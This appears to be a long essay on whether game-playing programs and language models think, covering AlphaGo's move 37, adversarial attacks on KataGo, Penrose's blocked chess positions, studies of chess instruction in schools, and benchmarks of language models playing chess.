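*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a stranger error. In one position, White can give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network divided its probability among three moves and ranked the checkmate second. Lin, Jin and colleagues traced the error to a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the mate. The probabilities changed sharply when they removed the pawn, and almost as sharply when they left it on the board and switched off the feature inside the network that detects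 it.

| White's move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn's detector switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen gives checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes knight | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes on d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The network's decision also depended on a relevant fact, which is that a black rook near the mating square does not defend it. When the researchers changed the activations as if the rook did defend it, the probability of the mating move fell from about 29 to 9 per cent, as it should if the capture no longer gave mate. So a sound reason and an irrelevant one both influenced the same decision. This was a single position, chosen because the network went wrong in it, so it doesn't show how often irrelevant pieces affect the network's choices this much.

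### Move 37

The most famous candidate for an original idea by a machine came from AlphaGo, a program that used search. In March 2016, it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, and won four. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone further from the edge than players thought sensible at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but the stone later proved valuable. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

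In *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Marta Halina assessed AlphaGo by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. Psychologists may credit an ape with insight if it appears to try out actions in its head and then does the right thing to reach food, rather than getting there through much trial and error. Halina argued that AlphaGo does something comparable when it simulates continuations before it plays, and that this "mental scenario building" is an important part of creative problem solving.

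Move 37 fits her account well. AlphaGo's search gives a bonus to likely moves, but a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 gets almost none of it, so it can collect the most visits only if the simulations that include it keep turning out well. AlphaGo therefore played the move because of what it found by following the consequences, not because the move resembled what experts do. Its value network had to judge those consequences, though, so the choice also depended on learned judgement.

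Halina also gave the main objection to calling this fully creative. The animals that interest psychologists can apply the same ability to unfamiliar problems, whereas AlphaGo could simulate only Go. It also had exact rules to simulate with, which an ape facing a new kind of box does not. I think this objection shows that AlphaGo's insight was limited, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo had none. If a person could imagine consequences only when playing Go, we would find that very odd, but we would still say they had imagined them.

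Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, move 78. AlphaGo had also put the chance of that move being played at about 1 in 10,000, and it played badly afterwards. Its simulations were a good guide only while the game followed moves that its networks had learned to rate as likely.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Other researchers later looked for such places deliberately. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but human amateurs could beat it.

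In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere as if the ring were safe, until it is too late to save it. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

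The obvious remedy is to train KataGo against the trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested this and two other defences by training a new attacker against each improved program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions that people built to show the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

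The defences often worked against attacks the programs had already encountered, but the new attackers mostly won with other versions of the same encirclement. The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step and might therefore process loops incorrectly. A transformer was also vulnerable, so the type of network can't be the whole explanation.

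KataGo's failure to recognize that some rings of stones are in danger counts more against the claim that it understands Go than an ordinary blunder would. Capturing is the most basic idea in the game, and a beginner can see that a ring with no way out is in danger. On Ryle's account of intelligent action, we judge a player by what they would do in other situations, and KataGo reliably does the wrong thing in some of these. What it has learned about capture works for nearly all the shapes that arise in normal play but fails for one family of them.

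### Penrose's blocked positions

The physicist Roger Penrose used a similar failure to argue for a much stronger conclusion. His book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) shows a chess position in which the pawns form an unbroken wall across the board. Black has two extra rooks and an extra bishop, but they can't get through. White can draw by moving the king around behind the wall. Deep Thought, a predecessor of Deep Blue, played White and took one of the rooks with a pawn, which opened the wall and left White in a lost position. Penrose took this as a sign that the machine could calculate but had no real understanding of the position.

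In 2017 the Penrose Institute published another position, in which Black has far more material, including three bishops that all move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, but chess programs evaluated the position as winning for Black.

We can explain these errors without deciding whether machines understand anything. An evaluation function gives a large score for extra rooks because extra rooks almost always win. Search might correct the score, but in a blocked position it finds nothing to change it until the fifty-move rule allows a draw, 100 half-moves later. A person can avoid the error by seeing that nothing can cross the wall, which covers every continuation at once. Penrose was right that this is a different and better way to handle such a position.

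Penrose was wrong if he thought that no computation could deal with blocked positions. Guid and Bratko, in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (2012), pointed out that an engine's score tends to grow with deeper search when a position can be won, and to stay flat when the defence can't be broken. A program can use this difference to recognise a blocked position. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind trained a group of AlphaZero players to play in different styles. The group solved twice as many of the study's hardest puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions. The researchers had added a variety of playing styles and a way of choosing among them, but nothing that Penrose would have called awareness. An ordinary engine may still give the wrong score in a blocked position, but this is a known weakness of particular programs rather than a limit on all machines.

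### People have blind spots too

Systematic errors don't prove that a player isn't thinking, because strong human players make them too. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known one and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the familiar mate and then looked for a quicker one. Many reported that there was none. But when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players of the same strength found the shorter one.

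The researchers also recorded where the players looked. While the players said they were searching for a new solution, their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the old one. Without their noticing, the idea they already had was directing their attention. These experts were clearly still thinking, and if anything, their mistake came from the knowledge that made them experts. The same can be said of a network that misses a winning sacrifice because it favors safe moves.

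An error that no person would make shows that a machine works differently, which is a poor reason to say that it isn't thinking. But it can be a good reason to doubt a particular claim about what the machine understands. One test is how far a correction spreads. A Go player who has lost one ring of stones, and has seen why, will usually notice the next one, even in another corner and with another shape. KataGo needed a great deal of further training and still lost to variations. Its idea of capture, if we call it one, is tied much more closely than a person's to the examples it was trained on.

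## Does skill at a board game carry over to other problems?

KataGo's skill at capturing stones did not carry over to every shape on the Go board. Many schools teach chess in the belief that skill carries over much further, and that children who learn to think at the board will also think better in mathematics. Psychologists call it *transfer* when practice on one task improves performance on another. Near transfer occurs between closely related tasks, such as driving two models of car, and far transfer occurs between tasks with little in common, such as chess and reading.

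### Are good chess players more intelligent?

Stronger chess players tend to have slightly higher cognitive ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four broad abilities: solving unfamiliar problems, knowledge gained from experience, short-term memory and mental speed. A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one.

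A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in ability account for about 6 per cent of the variance in chess skill. If ability and skill both follow a bell curve, the stronger of two randomly chosen players will have the higher ability about 58 per cent of the time, slightly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The relationship also seems to weaken as players get better. The correlation between chess skill and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems was 0.32 among players without a rating or rank and 0.14 among those with one. It was 0.32 among young people and 0.11 among adults. Chess skill was more closely related to ability with numbers (0.35) than to ability with shapes and space (0.13), which is surprising because players have to follow the positions of pieces on a board.

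Burgoyne and colleagues warn against reading too much into these comparisons. All the adults were ranked but most of the young players were not, so the effects of age and skill are hard to separate. The ranked players also had fairly similar ratings, and a narrow range makes any correlation look weaker. Height matters in basketball, for example, but it predicts performance much less well among professionals, because nearly all are tall.

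Sala and Gobet (2017) report in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that people who play chess score about half a standard deviation higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who don't. This difference doesn't show that chess makes anyone more intelligent, because people who are good at solving problems may be more likely to take up the game and keep playing it.

### Does learning chess help children at school?

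To find out whether learning chess improves other skills, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with others. Sala and Gobet (2016) combined 24 such studies in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* On average, the children who learned chess did better by 0.34 standard deviations overall, 0.38 in mathematics and 0.25 in reading. A gain of 0.38 would be an excellent result for a weekly lesson, since it would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 65th.

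But nearly all of these studies compared the chess players with a *passive* control group, children who carried on with school as usual. Any new activity with an enthusiastic instructor might make children keener on school. To rule this out, researchers need an *active* control group, which gets a different new activity. Sala and Gobet found only one chess study with such a group, and the benefit of chess in that study was just 0.10 standard deviations. They had far more results for music lessons and for training in working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time.

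| Training | Advantage over a passive control group | Advantage over an active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The numbers are in standard deviations on tests of other abilities and school subjects. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared when the children in the comparison group also had a new activity.

*Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports two experiments comparing chess with other board games and with normal lessons. In the first, 233 Italian pupils with an average age of eight and a half had 25 hours of chess, 25 hours of checkers or only their normal lessons. On a six-question mathematics test, the average scores after adjustment for age and earlier results were 1.64 for chess, 1.75 for checkers and 1.83 for normal lessons. These differences were well within what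 chance could produce. In the second experiment, 15 hours of chess or Go replaced some mathematics and science lessons. The chess class scored 2.30, the Go class 1.63 and a class with normal lessons 2.60. There was only one class of each kind, so the gaps may reflect the classes rather than the games.

The largest trial used a passive control group but was much stronger in other ways. In *Chess in Schools*, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 100 English primary schools, with 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten, to teach chess or not. An experienced player gave the chess pupils 30 hours of lessons. National tests a year after the lessons ended showed no evidence of a benefit in mathematics, science or reading, either overall or for children from poorer families.

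Sala, Foley and Gobet (2017), in *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills*, doubted this result. Foley was affiliated with the charity that had provided the lessons. The three objected that a test a year later could miss a short-lived gain. It could, but the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Chess in schools and community*, gives mathematics scores at the end of the following school year as the target, so the trial's researchers were looking for a lasting benefit. The three also objected that the mathematics test was too easy. About half the pupils scored above 75 per cent and had little room to improve, but the rest did have room, and the trial found no sign that chess had helped. A few months later, Sala and Gobet themselves counted the trial as support for the view that far transfer is difficult.

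A trial of this kind can miss a small effect. According to *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (2019), 141 large school trials of all sorts found an average gain of 0.06 standard deviations, with a typical margin of error of about 0.15 either way. One randomised chess trial in 113 Italian classes reported a gain of 0.34 in mathematics. So chess may help some children a little, but there is no good evidence that it makes them better at reasoning in general.

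In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task carries over to another to the extent that the two have elements in common. Much of a chess master's skill consists of knowing thousands of arrangements of chess pieces. These do not occur in algebra, so under this theory, knowing them should not help with it.

### Why we can't draw the same conclusions about machines

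Even if the correlation among people had been 0.9, we could infer little about engines from it. People play chess with the same brain they use for everything else, and they become good at it by learning. Someone who learns unusually fast probably has a good memory or reasons well, and those abilities are useful elsewhere. An engineer, however, can build a machine that only plays chess and has none of the abilities a person would need to play as well. Similarly, a fast time over ten kilometres is evidence that a runner has a strong heart, but a motorcycle can go much faster without one.

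The disappointing results in schools don't count against machines either. A child who gains nothing in mathematics from 30 hours of chess could already reason about many things before the first lesson. Chess failed to improve that general ability, whereas with an engine we want to know whether it has such an ability at all.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave another reason not to judge machines by human standards. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, so these feel effortless even though they require a huge amount of processing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and we find it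 hard because we are not very good at it.

If Moravec was right, how hard people find chess is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine to play. People chose chess as a test of intellect partly because they found it difficult. Moravec was describing the computers of his time, and neural networks have since become very good at recognising images. But his observation explains how Deep Blue could beat the world champion while still needing a person to move its pieces.

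### Skill and the ability to acquire skill

McDermott considered Deep Blue too narrow to be properly intelligent. To make that complaint precise, we need some way of measuring breadth. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at any single task is a bad measure of intelligence, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, his measure is the average, over those tasks, of

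*S* × *D* / (*P* + *E*).

*S* is the skill the system reaches at the task. *D* is the difficulty of generalising, or how far the test situations differ from those the system has already dealt with. *P* stands for *priors*, the relevant knowledge the system had before it began to learn, and *E* is the amount of relevant experience it had while learning. Chollet's full version also gives some tasks more weight than others and averages over different courses of training.

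Suppose two systems both reach a chess rating of 2000, system A after 5 million games and system B after 500 games. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *S* and *D* be 1 for both, and measure each system's built-in knowledge by the number of games it would take to learn it, say 100. System A then scores 1/(100 + 5,000,000), or about 0.0000002, and system B scores 1/(100 + 500), or about 0.0017. By this measure, B is about 8,300 times as efficient as A, even though their ratings are the same.

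Suppose we discover that B's programmers had given it an evaluation function that would have taken 5 million games to learn. B's *P* then rises to 5,000,000, and its advantage over A disappears. Deep Blue, which people tuned mostly by hand, was in a similar position.

AlphaZero started with far less knowledge of chess, but it trained on 44 million games, about 240 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day. The comparison somewhat favors people, because a beginner already knows what it means to attack, defend or block something. Chollet's measure would count that knowledge as part of *P*.

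Chollet also distinguished the process that acquires a skill from the program it produces. On his account, a finished chess engine that can no longer learn has skill but no intelligence. Any intelligence would be in AlphaZero's training procedure or, for Deep Blue, in the team that built it.

The measure is hard to apply because Chollet defined its quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that could do certain things, and nobody can calculate those lengths in general. The result also depends on which tasks we include. To test the idea in practice, he designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles whose latest version is ARC-AGI-3.

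Chollet's measure has a more basic limit as a test of thinking. Like Butlin's account of agency, it concerns how a player acquired an ability, and a slow learner may now calculate a rook ending as carefully as a quick one. The measure is therefore useful if "thinking" means a general capacity to deal with new problems, but much less useful if it means step-by-step reasoning during a game.

Other researchers define intelligence by success alone. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is the sum, over all environments *e* that a computer could simulate, of

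2^(−*K*(*e*)) × *V*(*e*),

where *V*(*e*) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment, and *K*(*e*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter deduct nothing for built-in knowledge or earlier training. If systems A and B both arrive fully trained, they get the same credit for chess. An engine built only for chess does badly under either definition because it succeeds at only one of a huge number of tasks. The definitions differ more on a system that can do many things but needed an immense amount of data to learn them, such as a language model.

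### AlphaZero's method and AlphaZero's networks

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, with the same kind of network and almost the same settings. One exception was the amount of randomness that made it try unusual moves, which Silver and colleagues adjusted to the typical number of legal moves in each game. In shogi it beat Elmo, a leading program, by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws. In Go it beat an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40.

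DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the chess network could not play Go. It had 4,672 outputs for moves, one for each way of moving a piece from each square. A Go network needs 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it learn Go faster. A person who takes up Go after chess at least knows that it helps to consider the opponent's reply, whereas AlphaZero did this only because its programmers had built search into the method.

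The method has carried over to problems well outside board games. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers by playing a single-player game in which each move is a step of the calculation and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables using 47 multiplications, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The best method known until then, from 1969, needed 49.

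This is a real form of generality, and Deep Blue lacked it because nobody could have used its chips to look for new mathematics. Still, people had to notice that the problem could be turned into a game, decide what counted as a move and work out how to score the result. Jefferson's general reasoner could transfer knowledge from one set of problems to another by itself, but researchers had to do this for AlphaZero and AlphaTensor.

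### Can language models learn to reason from games?

A language model is a better candidate for transfer, because a single network handles chess, algebra and everything else in the same words and symbols. What it learns from a game could in principle affect its answers on any subject. Researchers have tried to produce such transfer by training models on worked examples (supervised learning) and by rewarding the models' own good answers (reinforcement learning).

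Teaching chess to a language model has itself proved hard. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that an attempt by Hwang and colleagues in 2025 brought no meaningful improvement, whether the models were trained on rewards alone or on examples first. They suggest this is because rewards can only strengthen good answers that a model already gives sometimes, and models with little chess knowledge hardly ever give one. Step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems are plentiful online, but chess commentary seldom explains the reasoning in such detail.

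To get round this, Tang and colleagues created the missing examples. Stockfish solved about 40,000 chess puzzles, and a large language model took each solution and wrote an explanation as if it were working out the answer itself. A much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, learned from these explanations and was then trained with rewards on other puzzles. At first it solved almost none of the 900 test puzzles. It found the right first move in 40.9 per cent of them after studying the explanations and in 48.1 per cent after the training with rewards. The larger model that wrote the explanations found the right first move in only 40.8 per cent on its own.

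So the earlier failure doesn't show that language models can't learn chess from words. But a model that needs a chess engine's solutions to thousands of puzzles before it can make progress is far from working out the game by general reasoning. The results also cover only chess puzzles, so they aren't evidence that the skill carries over to other problems.

*SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu, Leon Guertler and colleagues, makes the best-known claim that games improve a language model's reasoning elsewhere. The researchers had a model play simple games against itself and rewarded it for winning. Training on just one of these, a two-player game called Kuhn poker that uses only three cards, raised the model's average results by 8.6 per cent in mathematics and 8.4 per cent in general reasoning, although the training included no mathematics problems. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games by expert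 players helped less. The researchers found that the model used habits from the game in mathematics, such as going through cases one by one and calculating what a choice is worth on average.

Thorndike and Woodworth's theory allows this kind of transfer, since poker and mathematics problems share these steps. But the model was a base model, which had learned to predict text, with little further training in answering questions. Such a model often can solve a problem but fails to set out its answer properly, so almost any practice at reasoning in words might help. When the researchers used a model that had already learned to reason at length, the average gain was only 2 per cent.

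In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, on chess itself. They started with conversations about chess and examples of reasoning from games between language models, then rewarded the model for legal moves and, above all, for moves that Stockfish ranked in its top three. When the model was given a list of legal moves, the proportion of its choices in Stockfish's top three rose from 13.4 to 40.2 per cent. The researchers also tested several versions of the model in other subjects. The percentage scores are more revealing than the paper's conclusion that training on chess may help with coding, mathematics and logic.

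| Training | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 25.9 | 18.6 | 25.2 |
| Chess examples | 30.4 | 15.4 | 27.5 |
| Chess examples, then rewards for chess | 48.0 | 19.3 | 25.2 |
| Chess examples, then rewards for mathematics | 42.4 | 19.7 | 25.2 |
| Rewards for mathematics only | 28.0 | 21.3 | 25.2 |

Full chess training nearly doubled the score on logic puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. The mathematics score rose by only 0.7 percentage points, about a fifth of one problem on a 30-problem test. The coding score did not change, and scores on three further tests of coding and reading fell slightly. As with the Italian schoolchildren, practice at mathematics raised mathematics scores more than chess did.

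The gain in logic is too large to dismiss, and the last two rows of the table help explain it. Rewards for mathematics raised the original model's logic score by only 2.1 points, but raised the score of a model that had already studied the chess examples by 12 points. So the examples seem to have prepared the model to benefit from rewards of either kind. Perhaps choosing a chess move and solving a logic puzzle both involve ruling out possibilities one after another, and the model learned to do this more thoroughly. But the examples also contained reasoning by other language models, some much stronger. The model may have learned from them how to work through a long problem, in which case examples about another subject might have worked just as well.

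Liu and colleagues suspect that their model depends partly on memory, because it played much worse without a list of legal moves. Chess training can evidently make a model better at logic puzzles even if the model still can't play chess properly on its own.

These experiments need the kind of control group that changed the findings on music lessons. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues trained an earlier Qwen model on mathematics and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when it was rewarded for correct answers. An improvement after training on a game may therefore have little to do with the game. Researchers can check this better with models than with children, because they can train identical copies, one on chess and another on equally long examples from a different subject,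 and give both the same tests.

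## What does chess show about language models?

Chess engines play better than any person and can do nothing else. General language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, can do many things but for years played chess badly. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A month later, leading models met in a chess exhibition on the data-science site Kaggle. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data in Sequential Domains* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025) reports that they often played illegal moves or made simple blunders. We would not expect such different results if chess measured a machine's general ability to reason.

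### How well do they play?

OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was an early exception. In 2023 it played at an estimated rating of about 1700, the level of a good club player, and it gave only its next move, without writing out any reasoning. Many newer models could hardly play, though they were better at most other things.

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that picked its moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of the legal moves, or make a move. Shannon had usually checkmated a random player in four or five moves. Yet 29 models without special training in reasoning won only 0.7 per cent of their games on average. Another 15, trained to reason at length before answering, won 45.4 per cent.

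Many of the defeats had little to do with chess, since the random player hardly ever gave checkmate. The models without reasoning training lost 71.9 per cent of their games because they didn't follow the instructions, for instance by naming one illegal move after another. GPT-4o never lost in this way, but it won only one game, lost two and drew 27. It usually couldn't beat an opponent that moved at random, even though it could see the legal moves whenever it liked and had 100 moves in which to win.

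OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, won all 30 games at its medium setting. Kolasani and colleagues also set o3 to reason less and had it play a real engine at various strengths. They estimated its rating at about 758 on Chess.com's scale, which is only slightly above average.

The models of 2026 are much stronger. *Game Arena* (2026) describes a Kaggle platform where language models play one another. In February, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a score of 1325 on the platform's scale, and xAI's Grok 4 had 773. All the models favoured the Sicilian Defence as an opening, and the differences between them appeared mostly after it.

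In October, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings on the Lichess scale by having each model play 32 games against a set of engines. With long reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol 2071. The median FIDE master, a title two steps below grandmaster, is rated 2470 on Lichess. We can't be sure which model is stronger, because the ratings are based on so few games. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess network that takes instructions in words, gives a margin of error of about 70 points either way for 100 games, and for 32 games it would be about 120.

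*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison, dates from November and ranks 39 models on the Kaggle platform, though not OpenAI's latest, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest chess rating, 1648, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 1437. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both have 1315. The weakest model is set at 0, so these ratings are not on the Lichess scale. By the Elo formula, Carbon should score about 87 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the same gap held on Lichess, Carbon would be rated a little over 2500 there, but this is a guess because it combines ratings from two separate pools of players.

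The version of GPT-4o that drew with a random player was from November 2024. Two years later, the best general models may be about as strong as titled human players, though still far weaker than the best engines.

### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A language model has read a great deal about chess, so it might find good moves without working anything out. Every game starts from the same position, and books and websites discuss the popular openings at length. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, therefore tested models on 500 positions of each of three kinds:

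- *Familiar* positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between players rated 2200 or more. They belong to well-known openings.
- *Less familiar* positions came from ten random legal moves by each side. None was in the database, but they still looked something like the early part of a game.
- *Unfamiliar* positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. A game could legally continue from them, but they would almost never arise between people who were trying to win.

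The models received each position as a line of text and had to name the best move, with a short justification. This is how often, in per cent, they failed to give a legal move:

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
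| Claude Opus 4.6, extended reasoning off | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The GPT rows use a different chess notation from the other two rows, so small differences between companies mean little. The rise from left to right appears in both notations.

The quality of the moves fell in the same way. Pleiss and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's legal moves lost an average of 26 in familiar positions, 292 in less familiar ones and 537 in unfamiliar ones, which is about as bad as giving away a rook. In unfamiliar positions, the three GPT models' legal moves were no better than random, except when GPT-5 reasoned for longer. With two seconds a move, Leela's average losses ranged from 4 to 54 across the three kinds of position. Leela made no illegal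 moves, but an engine chooses only among moves that its program has already found to be legal.

Part of the decline in quality may come from harder positions. Nobody gave the same positions to people, and chess masters also lose most of their memory advantage when the pieces are placed at random. The illegal moves are harder to explain this way, because the rules are the same in every position. Pleiss and colleagues argue that someone who has learned the rules should become slower in strange positions, not start breaking the rules. They cite an experiment in which experts and novices looked for double checks on boards with letters in place of the usual symbols. The letters slowed both groups, but both still made errors less than 1 per cent of the time.

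However, most of the illegal moves in unfamiliar positions were failures to get out of check, which a player must do at once. Random placement often leaves a king under attack, so the player to move was in check in 54 per cent of these positions, compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made 97 per cent of its illegal moves when in check. When it was not in check, only 0.9 per cent of its moves were illegal. Overlooking a check is a serious error, but beginners who know how the pieces move do it too. The quicker models' errors went beyond missed checks. Even with checks excluded, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7 per cent in less familiar positions to 51.7 per cent in unfamiliar ones.

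Claude's illegal-move rate of 72 per cent also needs correcting. In 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions, Claude began reasoning in words, against the instructions, and hit the researchers' length limit. They counted these answers as illegal moves. Without them, the rate is 54.3 per cent, though the remaining positions may have been easier.

The two GPT-5 rows are the best evidence here on whether a model reasons. At the moderate setting, GPT-5 wrote much more before it answered, and its illegal moves in unfamiliar positions fell from 65 to 12.4 per cent. It used about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on each of these positions, five times as many as on a familiar one. Pleiss and colleagues note that each extra thousand tokens brought a smaller proportional gain in unfamiliar positions, and they suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. Their suggestion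 is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in illegal moves. These positions were almost certainly in no book or database, so GPT-5 could not have recalled which moves were legal in them. A more natural explanation is that it worked some of them out from the way the pieces move.

The study includes none of the strongest models of late 2026, and the researchers gave only GPT-5 more than the lowest setting. Its data also suggest that recall can't explain today's ratings. In 50 simulated games made up of good moves, positions began to fall outside the database after about nine moves. A model rated 2201 has to find decent moves in dozens of positions that nobody has written about, though many will resemble positions that people have written about.

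### A small model with no words

A high score can be as misleading as a low one. Several teams have trained language models on chess and taken the models' success as a sign that they understand the game. Ethan Tang's *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) tests that inference with KinGPT, a model with only 25 million adjustable numbers. It was trained on 13.4 million positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired with the best move. It has never processed a sentence about chess and can't explain anything.

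On checkmate puzzles, KinGPT found a right move in 84.6 per cent of positions. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on games, commentary and chess websites, found one in 27.9 per cent. Its developers had written of its capacity to "comprehend and apply the rules of chess". Across 20 kinds of puzzle, KinGPT's first move was right 70.3 per cent of the time, compared with 53.6 per cent for C1-4B, which Zhenwei Tang and colleagues trained on written explanations. The two models were tested on different random samples of puzzles, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of nearly 17 points.

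Ethan Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the scores of chess-trained language models. The comparison supports a weaker conclusion, that if a model without language can score higher, a high score is not evidence of the understanding people ascribe to the larger models. The larger models might still reach their answers in a different way from KinGPT, and Tang did not look inside KinGPT to see how it works. It could not have simply looked up the test answers, because he kept the test positions out of its puzzle data. Leela's network looks ahead in difficult puzzles, and KinGPT might do something similar on a small scale.

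Puzzles are also a special case, because each one has a winning move to find. Tang trained another version of KinGPT only on positions from games between engines. It found the right move in 2.2 per cent of the checkmate positions, and only 28.3 per cent of its answers were legal. He suggests that skill at puzzles is hard to learn from game positions. But this version trained on about 1/245 as many positions, so the amount of data may matter more than the kind.

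### A program that explains its moves

An engine can't take the kind of oral examination that Turing mentioned as a test of understanding. Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton built Queen, a system that plays at about grandmaster level and gives reasons in English.

Queen joins two networks. One is Leela's BT5, which has no language. The other is SmolLM3, a small general language model with little or no training in chess. Connections between them let the language model draw on Leela's activations while it writes. The training had three stages:

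1. The researchers trained only the connections and some new symbols for pieces and squares, using questions that a program could mark. Some asked which pieces stood on a given line, and harder ones asked what would attack a square after several more moves.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote explanations of 15,000 positions. From the ones without errors, Queen learned to produce some prose, a best move and the continuation it expected.
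3. Queen then improved through a kind of search in words. For each position it proposed three moves and explained the position after each one. Another language model merged the three explanations into an explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to discard those that led to worse moves, trained Queen on the rest, and repeated the process.

Seven rounds of the last stage raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697. The method is close to AlphaZero's but uses explanations instead of visit counts. Queen's rating is near that of the median grandmaster on Lichess, but Leela's network alone is rated 2987, so some of the network's skill is lost when it is put into words. In a separate 200-game test, Badanin put Queen at 2354 on a scale that depends on a weakened Stockfish and can't be compared with Lichess ratings.

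Bhaskar and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Sol rate each model from 1 to 5 on whether it used ideas such as forks and pins correctly and described the moves accurately.

| Model | Rating | First moves without a mistake in tactical puzzles | Conceptual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 2.94 |
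| C1-4B | Lost every game | 43.2% | 2.16 |

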